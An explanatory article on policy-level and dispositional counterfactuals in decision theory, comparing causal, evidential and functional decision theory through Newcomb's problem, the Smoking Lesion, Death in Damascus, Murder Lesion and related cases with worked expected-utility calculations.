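# Policy-Level and Dispositional Counterfactuals in Decision Theory

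## Decisions, counterfactuals and links that are not causal

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her options would lead to. Much of it rests on counterfactuals, which are claims about what would be true if something were different. In the usual treatment, the agent imagines acting differently and works out what would follow. Policy-level and dispositional counterfactuals start from a larger change. The agent supposes that she had a different policy (a rule that assigns an act to each observation she might make) or a different disposition (a standing feature that settles how she would act in a kind of situation), or that the decision function behind her choice gave a different output. Philosophers became interested in these suppositions because of puzzles in which an act and an outcome are correlated although neither causes the other. The two standard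 theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), give conflicting answers to most of these puzzles, and people who propose new theories test them on the same cases.

### Expected utility and what to hold fixed

An option's expected utility is a weighted average of how good its possible outcomes are. The agent takes each outcome *o*, multiplies its utility U(*o*) by its probability if she does *a*, and adds up the results:

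EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* if *a*) · U(*o*)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates a difficulty with the word "if" using the example of a student before an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass, and also if he is going to fail, so he may as well not study. His mistake is to hold the chance of passing fixed when he compares studying with not studying. Suppose passing has a utility of 100, the effort of studying has a utility of −10, and studying raises the chance of passing from 0.4 to 0.8. Then studying has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.4 × 100 = 40.

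An agent can also make the opposite mistake to the student's and hold too little fixed. Someone at the edge of a cliff might reason that she would never jump without a parachute, so if she jumped she would have one, and jumping would therefore be safe. The encyclopedia uses this example to warn against such suppositions. A theory of choice has to explain why an agent may suppose that the chance of passing varies with the act, but not that having a parachute does.

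EDT and CDT fill in the "if" differently. Evidential decision theorists use conditional probability, P(*o* | *a*), which is the probability of *o* and *a* together divided by the probability of *a*. It measures how strongly the agent should expect *o* on learning that she does *a*:

EDT: EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*)

Causal decision theorists use the probability of a counterfactual. If "*a* □→ *o*" stands for "if she were to do *a*, *o* would result", the formula becomes:

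CDT: EU(*a*) = Σ P(*a* □→ *o*) · U(*o*)

Robert Stalnaker suggested this second formula in a 1972 letter, and Gibbard and Harper (1981) developed it into a theory in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. The two formulas give the same ranking in most everyday choices. For example, studying is evidence that a student will pass because it helps the student pass. The rankings can differ when an act is evidence of something it does nothing to cause.

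### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case of this kind is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick introduced to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Earlier, a predictor forecast her choice, put the million in the opaque box if and only if he expected her to take that box alone, and left. Nozick described the forecast as almost certainly correct, and *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) puts the predictor's accuracy at 99%. With dollars standing for utility, the payoffs are as follows.

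| | He forecast one box | He forecast both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

For EDT the calculation uses the 99% directly:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So an evidential decision theorist takes one box. A causal decision theorist starts from the fact that the million is already there or already missing, and that nothing the agent does now can alter this. Let *p* be the agent's probability that the million is there. It is the same *p* whichever act she imagines:

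One box: *p* × $1,000,000

Both boxes: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more for every value of *p*, so the causal decision theorist can choose without knowing *p*. If she is confident that she will take both boxes, her *p* should be about 0.01, which on CDT makes taking one box worth $10,000 and taking both worth $11,000. On EDT, taking both is also worth $11,000, but taking one is worth $990,000. For such an agent, the theories therefore differ only on the value of the act she is going to forgo.

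The conflict can arise even when the agent thinks the predictor is only slightly better than chance. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, calculated that it arises whenever the agent's estimate of the predictor's average reliability exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With these prizes, the threshold is 0.5005.

People who favour taking one box point out that those who do so usually leave with $1 million, while those who take both usually leave with $1,000. Causal decision theorists accept this but answer that the predictor has set up a situation that rewards irrational choosers, and that each person who took one box would have had $1,000 more if she had taken both. Much of the disagreement is about whether that counterfactual is the right one to use.

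The CDT formula also needs some care where chance is involved. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, gives the example of a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Perhaps there is no fact about how the coin would land if the agent took the bet. In that case neither "she would lose $99" nor "she would lose $100" is true, both have probability zero, and the formula values a terrible bet at zero, the same as declining it. David Lewis's version of CDT avoids this. His agent divides her belief among dependency hypotheses, each a full account *K* of how the things she cares about depend on her act, and a hypothesis may specify chances where it cannot specify results:

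EU(*a*) = Σ P(*K*) · U(*a* and *K*)

In Newcomb's problem, only two hypotheses matter: the million is there whatever she does, or it is missing whatever she does. The sum is the same as before.

### Why the past stays fixed

CDT's calculation in Newcomb's problem depends on giving *p* the same value in both lines, but ordinary English does not require this. Gallow imagines a person who took both boxes in front of a perfect predictor and went home with $1,000. It sounds right to say that if she had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would have the million. It also sounds right to say that if she had taken one box, the predictor would still have forecast both, and she would have nothing. CDT recommends taking both boxes only if the agent reasons in the second way, which holds the forecast fixed.

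Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, explained how opposite counterfactuals can both sound true. In his example, borrowed from P. B. Downing, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask so soon after a quarrel. If he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and then Jack would help. Lewis called this second line of reasoning back-tracking, because it runs from a change in the present to a change in the past that would explain it. He thought that counterfactuals are vague and that the right conversation can make a back-tracking one true. Without such prompting, people return to what he called the standard resolution, on which the quarrel still happened and Jim asked despite his pride.

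In most cases, the standard resolution amounts to holding history fixed until shortly before the supposed event, inserting the event with as little disturbance as possible, and letting the laws of nature run forward from there. Lewis thought this recipe worked for familiar cases, but he did not accept it as a complete analysis because it rules out time travel and backward causation by stipulation. In Newcomb's problem, the recipe leaves the forecast and the contents of the box unchanged.

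Decision-making gives another reason to prefer this reading. An agent who deliberates wants to know what she can affect, and a back-tracking counterfactual mixes this up with what her act would reveal about things she can't affect. The person on the cliff makes this mistake when she reasons back from the jump to the parachute. In 1981 Lewis criticized the non-causal theory for "managing the news", meaning that it recommends acts because they would be welcome evidence about matters beyond the agent's control.

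Gallow also uses the notion of "control" to explain the word "causal" in causal decision theory (CDT). Suppose a rock is already flying towards a window you want broken, and if you throw your own rock, it will knock the first one aside and break the window. Your throw would cause the breakage, but the window will break whether or not you throw. You therefore have no influence over whether it breaks, and CDT gives you no reason to throw.

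Yudkowsky and Soares think CDT is wrong to hold the forecast fixed. An agent who compares her acts this way imagines situations in which her choice and the forecast vary independently, although she believes the predictor is right 99 times in 100. They object that EDT makes the opposite mistake of preserving correlations that the agent has no reason to expect to survive a change in her choice.

### Cutting the arrows into the act

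The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a graphical method for applying the rule "hold fixed everything the act does not affect" step by step. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. In a graph of Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the agent's character to her act and another from her character to the forecast. The forecast determines the contents of the opaque box, and the contents and the act together determine the payoff.

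When an observer learns that the agent takes one box, he can infer backwards to her character and then forwards to the forecast and the million. Conditional probability includes that detour. Pearl's operator do(act = one box) excludes it, in three steps: delete every arrow that points into the act, set the act to "one box", and recompute only the variables downstream of the act. With *c* for the agent's character, the difference comes down to one term:

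P(million | one box) = Σ P(million | *c*) · P(*c* | one box)

P(million | do(one box)) = Σ P(million | *c*) · P(*c*)

An agent might think she is equally likely to be a one-boxer or a two-boxer by character, where her character determines her act. Conditioning on taking one box makes her certain that she is a one-boxer, which raises the probability of the million to 0.99. Intervening on her act with the do-operator leaves her credence in each character at 0.5, so the probability of the million is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5. The probability is also 0.5 if she takes both boxes, so the expected payoff is $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both.

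If the agent observes *x* before choosing, EDT ranks acts by the expected utility given *x* and the act, and CDT by the expected utility given *x* and do(act). *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes the data needed to estimate each quantity. For EDT, one could observe similar agents facing the problem and record their choices and payoffs. For CDT, one would run a randomised trial, assigning acts to agents in a way that the predictor could not have foreseen. In Newcomb's problem, the observational data would show that people who take one box mostly get the million. In the trial, both groups would find the million equally often, and those assigned both boxes would average $1,000 more.

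### Three more cases

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes before she chooses. The predictor put $1,000,000 in one box if and only if he predicted that she would take only that box on seeing the money there. Suppose she sees the million. CDT favours taking both boxes, which yields $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000. Here EDT agrees, because she already knows what the box contains and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. This is awkward for both theories, because a competent predictor who knows that she reasons this way will leave the box empty, so she will seldom see the million. Some theories that rank whole policies favour taking only the box with the million, even when she can see the money.

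The Prisoner's Dilemma between exact copies has no predictor. Two agents who reason in exactly the same way sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. An agent who follows EDT cooperates because her choice is conclusive evidence of her copy's choice, so she compares $1,000,000 for cooperating with $1,000 for defecting. An agent who follows CDT defects, since she cannot affect her copy's choice and defecting adds $1,000 whatever the copy does.

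The payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, and Lewis argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. The essential features, he pointed out, are that the agent cannot influence whether she gets the million, and that she gets it if and only if some potentially predictive process indicates that she will decline the thousand. It does not matter whether anyone makes a forecast, or whether it comes before the choice. The clearest example of such a process is a simulation, which shows what a replica of the agent does in a replica of her predicament. A fellow prisoner who thinks as she does is such a replica. Lewis concluded that she should defect however alike the two prisoners are, and however sure she is that they will choose alike.

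Causal decision theorists use the Smoking Lesion case against EDT. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. If she treats smoking as a sure sign of the lesion and abstaining as a sure sign of its absence, her expected payoff under EDT is $990,000 for abstaining and $11,000 for smoking, the same as in Newcomb's problem, so she abstains. Under CDT she smokes, because abstaining does not protect her from cancer. Most people find CDT's answer the sensible one here, including many who would take one box in Newcomb's problem.

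Defenders of EDT can contest the verdict with the tickle defence, developed by Ellery Eells, which holds that the lesion can influence the agent's choice only through her desires. If she already feels the craving, she already has that evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds no more. EDT then permits her to smoke. The same argument, though, leads EDT to recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the agent knows the beliefs and desires on which the predictor relied. It also assumes a good deal of self-knowledge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several philosophers doubt every agent has it. Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject EDT, nevertheless regard the Smoking Lesion as confused. If the agent belongs to a population that follows EDT, nobody in it smokes, so the correlation that was supposed to deter her does not exist. They recommend that philosophers drop the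 example. It remains useful as an illustration of a purely statistical link.

### Three ways to go together without causing

In none of these cases does the act cause the thing it goes with, but the explanation of the link varies.

In the Smoking Lesion, a common cause links smoking and cancer. The lesion produces the craving to smoke and the cancer by separate routes, and the cancer would take the same course whatever the agent's reasoning led her to do.

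In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the link is a forecast based on the agent's character. On a causal graph this is also a common cause structure, since her character affects both the act and the forecast. Gibbard and Harper therefore held that a consistent agent must treat the cases alike, and either take both boxes and smoke or take one box and abstain. Yudkowsky and Soares dispute this with a thought experiment about binding commitments. If a CDT agent could bind herself to taking one box before the predictor makes his forecast, she would, because the commitment would cause him to forecast one box. She would decline a commitment never to smoke, because it would not affect the lesion. The predictor responds to facts about how she will choose, unlike the lesion, so the cases differ even by CDT's standards, at least for an agent who can act early enough.

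The copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma make the same choice because both run the same computation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to two working calculators that each add 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be nearly certain that the other shows it too. The calculators may well have a shared history, but the inference would hold just as well if two species on opposite sides of the universe had built them independently. It would not hold for their colour, because if both happen to be pink, painting one green gives no reason to expect the other to be green. Subjunctive dependence is the term in functional decision theory (FDT) for the link through a shared computation.

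A predictor can forecast an agent's choice from her character or by carrying out the same computation she does. If he runs a detailed simulation of her deliberation, he has in effect built Lewis's replica. If he relies on a questionnaire, or on what people of her age and profession tend to do, he may never reproduce any of her reasoning. Both methods could be right 99% of the time, and the standard statement of Newcomb's problem does not specify which he uses. The arithmetic of EDT and CDT is the same in either case, but applying a theory that gives weight to shared computation requires knowing the predictor's method.

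### What to suppose, and what to let vary

Later theories differ from CDT and EDT, and from one another, in what the agent supposes to be different and what she allows to vary with it. She may suppose a change in her act, the output of her decision function, her policy or her disposition. She may then allow only the causal effects of that change to vary, or also whatever else computes the same function.

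MacDermott and colleagues use a Prisoner's Dilemma between copies to show that the choice of graph is independent of the choice between evaluating acts and evaluating policies. Both prisoners are programs with identical source code, and the agent supposes that her policy is different. If she means that the code compiled differently only in her own machine, her copy's policy stays the same and she defects. If she means that the code compiles differently wherever it runs, her copy's policy changes with hers and she cooperates. A logical-causal model represents this second supposition, because changing a decision function in the model changes every process that computes it. In transparent Newcomb the two kinds of graph are the same, and the agent's decision depends on whether she evaluates her act given what she has seen or evaluates a policy without conditioning on it. FDT, as they characterise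 it, uses the logical-causal graph and evaluates the policy.

A causal decision theorist can evaluate acquiring a disposition, as well as performing an act, and still rely only on causal links. Acquiring a disposition to take one box before the forecast would cause the predictor to put the million in place, so by CDT's standard it is a good disposition to acquire. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that someone can accept this and still hold that taking one box, when the time comes, is irrational.

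## How functional decision theory evaluates an act

Functional decision theory (FDT) ranks acts by expected utility, as CDT and EDT do, but it interprets "if the agent does *a*" differently. The agent treats her choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function that takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. She asks what would follow if this same function returned a different act and everything that depends on its output changed too. Yudkowsky and Soares set out the theory in 2017 and revised their paper in 2018. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) added new cases against CDT.

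FDT has two main forerunners. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) extended causal graphs to cover correlated computations and represented the decision-maker as one of them. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (2009) ranks whole rules for responding to inputs. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017), the conference version of the later article, calls FDT a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's.

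### Subjunctive dependence

In the example of the two calculators, both displays depend on the answer to the sum, and neither depends on the other. If the answer were different, both displays would be different. Yudkowsky and Soares generalise this: when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function. The chance of a fault in one machine weakens the link but does not remove it.

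FDT treats causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. "Functional Decision Theory: A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality" gives the example of a scribe in Paris who writes down whatever a calculator shows. The display causes her note, and she would have written something else if the output had been different. FDT therefore keeps every consequence of an act that CDT counts, such as a student's better chance of passing if he studies. It also counts things that would differ even though the act does not cause them, just as a second calculator in Tokyo would show a different result if the first one did. Mere correlation, such as the two calculators happening to be the same colour, does not count.

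Yudkowsky and Soares do not give a strict definition that covers every instance. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, reconstructs one from their explanation. On this reading, *B* subjunctively depends on *A* in any of these cases:

- *A* and *B* describe physical events, and the second causally depends on the first.
- *A* states what the agent's decision function returns on some input, and *B* follows logically from *A*.
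- *A* states what the function returns, and *B* describes the agent's resulting physical act.

Every causal dependence is then also a subjunctive dependence, and whenever one thing subjunctively depends on another, each is evidence about the other. But some subjunctive dependences are not causal, and one thing can be evidence about another without any subjunctive dependence between them. The definition leaves open how to reason about a fixed function returning an output it does not actually return, and how similar two processes must be to count as computing the same function.

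### The formula and the graph

The FDT formula reuses Pearl's do-operator but applies it to a different variable. If *P* stands for the agent's probabilities, *G* for her graph and *x* for what she has observed, the expected utility of an act is:

FDT: EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)) · U(*o*)

Here FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) is a variable in the agent's model that stands for what her decision function returns on those inputs. She evaluates an act as follows:

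1. She adds a node for the output of her decision function on her present input.
2. She draws an arrow from this node to every process that computes the function or reliably tracks its output. Her own act is one, and a copy's act or a predictor's forecast may be another. She draws the ordinary causal arrows as well.
3. She sets the node to one of the available acts and leaves everything that is not downstream of it as it was.
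4. She recomputes the downstream variables in order, ending with the payoff.
5. She does the same for each other act, compares the expected payoffs and performs the act with the highest.

A CDT agent follows much the same procedure but sets the node for her physical act, so a forecast that shares a source with the act does not change. *Cheating Death in Damascus* summarizes the difference: "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." This describes how an FDT agent evaluates her options. FDT still recommends an act and does not advise her to acquire a different algorithm.

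The model refers to itself, since it contains a variable for the result of running the function on that same model. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that this is harmless, because the agent can have a variable for the result without knowing its value, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build data structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

Finding the right graph is harder. Pearl explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but no comparable method exists for arrows that start from a function. Yudkowsky and Soares take the graph as given and call this gap perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. In the cases below, whoever applies the theory has to judge which arrows to draw, and the verdict can depend on that judgement.

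### Newcomb's problem

In the graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the function's node to the agent's act and to the predictor's forecast. A separate node represents whether the predictor is right in this case, and he has a 0.99 probability of being right. His forecast matches the function's output if he is right and is the opposite if he is wrong. The forecast determines what the opaque box contains.

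The probability of the million becomes 0.99 when the agent sets the node to "one box" and 0.01 when she sets it to "both boxes". EDT uses the same probabilities, so the expected payoffs are again $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both.

The act, the forecast and the contents of the opaque box all vary with the output. The predictor's accuracy, his rule for filling the box and the $1,000 in the transparent box stay fixed. FDT recommends taking only the opaque box.

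An agent who follows this reasoning can be almost certain that she will take one box and 99% sure that the million is there. Under functional decision theory, she should still leave the extra $1,000, because to evaluate taking both boxes she has to set the node again, and the forecast changes with it. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that she need not believe that any signal travels back in time. They think it is a mistake to imagine her act changing while the forecast stays the same, and they compare it to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 although the sum is still 7336. A causal decision theorist would return to the original dispute and answer that the forecast, unlike the sum, is a past event.

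FDT and EDT can differ if the predictor uses a cruder method. *Cheating Death in Damascus* supposes that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, that the agent has blue eyes, and that she knows the predictor looks only at eye colour. The graph then has no arrow from her function's output to the forecast. The probability of the million is therefore the same for both acts, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more and FDT recommends it.

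### Copies of the agent

In the Prisoner's Dilemma between exact copies, the function's node has an arrow to each prisoner's act. If the output is "cooperate", both cooperate and the agent gets $1,000,000. If it is "defect", both defect and she gets $1,000, so she cooperates. The payoff rules and the lack of communication stay fixed under either output. The outcomes in which only one prisoner defects have zero probability, so the $1,001,000 for defecting alone, which tempts a CDT agent, adds nothing to the expected utility of either output.

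She does not have to be certain that the other prisoner is a copy. Suppose she gives probability *r* to his computing her function, and thinks that otherwise he cooperates with some probability *c* that has nothing to do with it. Then the formula gives:

Cooperate: *r* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *r*) × *c* × $1,000,000

Defect: $1,000 + (1 − *r*) × *c* × $1,000,000

Cooperating is better whenever *r* is above 0.001. The threshold is this low because mutual cooperation pays a thousand times as much as mutual defection.

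Yudkowsky and Soares extend the reasoning to groups. In their example, it costs $1,000 to reach a voting booth, and an agent receives $1,000,000 if and only if she and nine others all vote. If all ten follow CDT and know this about one another, each will vote only if she already expects the rest to. If all ten follow FDT, each treats the ten decisions as outputs of the same reasoning and compares $999,000 for voting with nothing for staying at home. The agents only need to reason alike about this choice and don't have to care about one another.

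### Links that are only statistical

A lesion does not compute anything, so in the graph of the Smoking Lesion no arrow runs from the agent's function to the lesion or the cancer. But the lesion makes people love smoking, and what an agent values is an input to her decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore use two function nodes: one for an agent who values smoking at $1,000, which controls the act of someone with the lesion, and one for an agent who values it at −$1, which controls the act of someone without it. The agent cannot tell by introspection which function she is running.

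Suppose she is running the first function. Let *p* be her probability that she has the lesion, and *q* her probability that the second function outputs "smoke". A person with the lesion has a 1% chance of escaping cancer, worth $10,000, and a person without it has a 99% chance, worth $990,000.

Smoke: *p* × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)

Abstain: *p* × $10,000 + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)

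The output changes only what she does if she has the lesion. The lesion, the cancer and the other function's output stay fixed. Smoking is therefore worth *p* × $1,000 more than not smoking. With *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0, smoking is worth $500,500 and not smoking is worth $500,000. FDT thus recommends both taking one box and smoking, a combination that Gibbard and Harper had ruled out for a consistent agent.

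The agent in this model does not know her own desires, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Eells that this is contrived. They and Levinstein make more use of XOR Blackmail, a case from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if exactly one of two things holds: there are no termites and she will pay on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she will refuse. The letter arrives and explains all this.

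An EDT agent pays. Given the letter, paying makes her certain that the house has no termites and refusing makes her certain that it has them, so she compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000. In the FDT graph, an arrow runs from her function to the prediction, and so to whether the letter comes, but none runs to the termites. If the probability of termites before the letter was 0.1, her expected losses are:

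Pay: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,900

Refuse: 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

The FDT agent refuses, because being disposed to pay would affect when she receives letters but not whether she has termites. *Cheating Death in Damascus* also charges her the $1,000 when there are termites and she would have paid, although no letter would come. Refusing still ranks higher. A CDT agent also refuses, but she holds both the letter and the termites fixed.

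### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper popularised a problem in which CDT's recommendation depends on what the agent expects herself to do. In the version in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He predicted yesterday where she would be, he is a perfect predictor, and he must go to the place he predicted. She can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. She survives only if she and Death are in different cities, and survival is worth $1,000 to her.

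Let *p* be her probability that she will stay. Because Death predicts perfectly, *p* is also her probability that he will be in Damascus, and CDT holds that probability fixed while she compares her options:

Stay: (1 − *p*) × $1,000

Flee: *p* × $1,000 − $1

If she is 90% sure that she will stay, staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899. But as she becomes more confident that she will flee, staying looks better. The philosopher James Joyce proposed that she keep revising her probabilities until the two options are equally good. This happens when her probability of staying is *p* = 0.5005 and each option is worth $499.50, and Joyce then permits either act. She knows that she will die in both cases, so if she flees, she pays $1 for nothing.

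In the FDT graph, arrows run from her function to her own location and to Death's, so both locations vary with the function's output, while Death's accuracy and the cost of the journey stay fixed. Staying is worth $0 and fleeing is worth −$1, so she stays. Death could look her up in an appointment book instead of running her reasoning in his head. If the book is a reliable guide to where she will be, the paper treats its entries as dependent on her function's output.

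The difference costs the agent more in Arif Ahmed's Random Coin case. Fleeing is now free, but for $1 the agent can buy a coin whose fall even Death cannot predict and use it to choose her city. On FDT, buying the coin is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499, and staying or fleeing without it is worth nothing. On CDT, Death's location is independent of her choice, so the better of the two cities is always worth at least $500 and the coin is a waste of money. Levinstein and Soares find it hard to believe that even committed causal decision theorists would decline to buy the coin, but they allow that some other version of CDT might recommend buying it.

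### An option that causal reasoning rules out

Levinstein and Soares built another case, Death on Olympus, to apply to every standard version of CDT. The agent can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. As before, Death has perfectly predicted where she will be, and escaping him is worth $1,000. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her. After the cost of the climb, dying there is therefore worth $500 and surviving there is worth −$1. *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives these payoffs in dollars:

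| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| She goes to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| She stays in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| She climbs Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Wherever Death is, the agent would do better in either city than on Olympus, so Olympus is causally dominated and no standard version of CDT can recommend the climb. A CDT agent goes to one of the cities, meets Death there and gets nothing. On FDT, Death's location varies with the agent's output, so she compares only the payoffs on the table's diagonal, which are 0, 0 and 500, and climbs.

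Yudkowsky and Soares argue that dominance cannot settle such a dispute, because each way of supposing an act has its own dominance relation. The cities dominate Olympus if the agent holds Death's location fixed, but Olympus is the best option if she instead holds fixed the match between her location and his.

Taking one box in Newcomb's problem is also causally dominated, so a causal decision theorist who takes both boxes can give the same answer here. That answer is harder to defend in Death on Olympus because neither city is a stable choice. Someone who has decided to take both boxes still thinks that is best, but an agent who settles on Damascus immediately has reason to prefer Aleppo, and vice versa. She would be turning down a certain $500 for an escape that she knows will not happen.

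### Murder Lesion

Joyce's Murder Lesion appears to be a counterexample to FDT because the seemingly important correlation comes from a lesion rather than a predictor. The agent has a gun aimed at a despot. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing −30, and not shooting 0. In her population, 20% of people have a lesion that steadies their nerve but makes their hands tremble. 80% of people with the lesion shoot, and they always miss. 10% of people without it shoot, and they always hit.

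Two-thirds of the people who shoot therefore have the lesion, and the average payoff among everyone who shoots is about −17. A CDT agent values shooting less as she grows more confident that she will shoot, and she settles where her probability of having the lesion is 0.25 and both options are worth 0. *Cheating Death in Damascus* points out that if the correlation were nearly perfect, she would still shoot a quarter of the time, for an average payoff of −7.5. FDT would give the same answer if it used CDT's graph with the function's node in place of the act. That would be awkward for FDT's defenders, who blame CDT's failures on its neglect of subjunctive dependence.

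Levinstein and Soares reply that this graph is impossible because it has an arrow from the lesion to the function's output. A fixed function returns the same output on the same inputs, whatever is wrong with the agent's brain. The lesion must therefore affect her act by some other route, which the original story does not specify.

They work through one possibility. Each person has one of two built-in algorithms. The first shoots automatically with probability *y*, and the second automatically holds fire with probability *y*. Otherwise, both do whatever FDT recommends. People with the lesion have the first algorithm with probability *x* and the second with probability 1 − *x*, and for people without the lesion these probabilities are swapped. The function's output then controls the act with probability 1 − *y*, whether or not the agent has the lesion, and the value it adds by being "shoot"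 is:

(1 − *y*) × (0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10) = 2 − 2*y*

This is positive unless *y* is 1, and "hold fire" adds nothing, so FDT recommends shooting. The calculation varies only the acts of people whose acts the function controls, while holding the lesion and the automatic acts fixed.

People who shoot can still do badly on average. With *x* = 0.9 and *y* = 0.8, their average payoff is about −8, mostly because so many of them have the lesion and shoot automatically. Changing the output to "hold fire" would not help those people, and it would lower the average for the whole population by 0.4. Levinstein and Soares conclude that the losses come from factors that FDT does not control.

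Their model does not quite fit Joyce's story. If FDT recommends shooting, the stated frequencies of 80% and 10% require (1 − *x*)*y* = 0.2 and *xy* = 0.9. Adding these gives *y* = 1.1, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. Other models can fit the frequencies, and Levinstein and Soares accept that the correct answer may change if the details are filled in differently. The reply therefore shows that the objection used the wrong graph, but does not settle what an FDT agent should do in the case as Joyce described it.

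Andy Egan's Psychopath Button raises the same question about how to draw the arrows in the causal graph. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like a world without them, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press it, and she does not want to die. If being a psychopath consists in how one would act in various circumstances, the output of her decision function helps determine whether she is one, and FDT recommends not pressing the button. If psychopathy is instead a condition that partly causes her act by bypassing her reasoning, *Cheating Death in Damascus* suggests modelling the case like Murder Lesion.

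### One output or a whole policy

The FDT formula sets the function's output for the agent's present input *x*, not a policy that assigns an output to every input she might receive. Her observations determine which node she sets in the FDT formula, whereas in CDT they change her probabilities.

Transparent Newcomb shows how this works. The graph has one node for the output on seeing the million and another for the output on seeing an empty box. The agent sees the million, so she sets the first and leaves the second alone. With *q* as her probability of taking both boxes if the million is missing, Yudkowsky and Soares calculate:

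One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × *q* × $1,000 = $990,000 + *q* × $10

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × *q* × $1,000 = $10,010 + *q* × $990

FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 behind. In the second calculation, the million has a probability of only 0.01, even though she can see it, because she does not condition on what she sees. She reasons that if her function had returned "both boxes" for this input, she would probably have received a different input.

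Choosing a whole policy would lead to the same act here, since the best output on seeing the million doesn't depend on what she would do on seeing an empty box. The two methods can recommend different acts when the value of an output for one input depends on the output for another. Suppose two copies of an agent receive different numbers, 1 and 2, and each must write A or B. They win a prize only if their letters differ. The copy that receives 1 chooses the output for 1, but the formula keeps her existing probabilities for the output for 2. If she thinks A and B are equally likely for 2, her options are tied. The other copy faces the same tie, and if both break it alphabetically, they both write A and lose.

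An agent who ranks policies avoids this. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes a procedure that calculates the expected utility of every mapping from inputs to outputs, selects the best one, and then applies it to the input received. Two of the four mappings in the example, "A on 1, B on 2" and the reverse, win the prize. The copies break the tie in the same way, so they select the same mapping and write different letters. Agents who choose single outputs can also win if they happen to start with the right beliefs about each other's outputs, but the formula does not supply those beliefs.

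Yudkowsky and Soares say in their notes that they prefer a version of FDT that ranks policies, the form MacDermott and colleagues describe. They ranked single outputs instead to keep the paper simple, and as far as they could tell, the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

### "The Global Perspective"

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no decision theory does best in every situation, since someone could always reward people for following a rival theory. But they believe functional decision theory matches or beats causal and evidential decision theory in all fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in the problem at hand. They have no formal definition of fairness, and the claim remains controversial.

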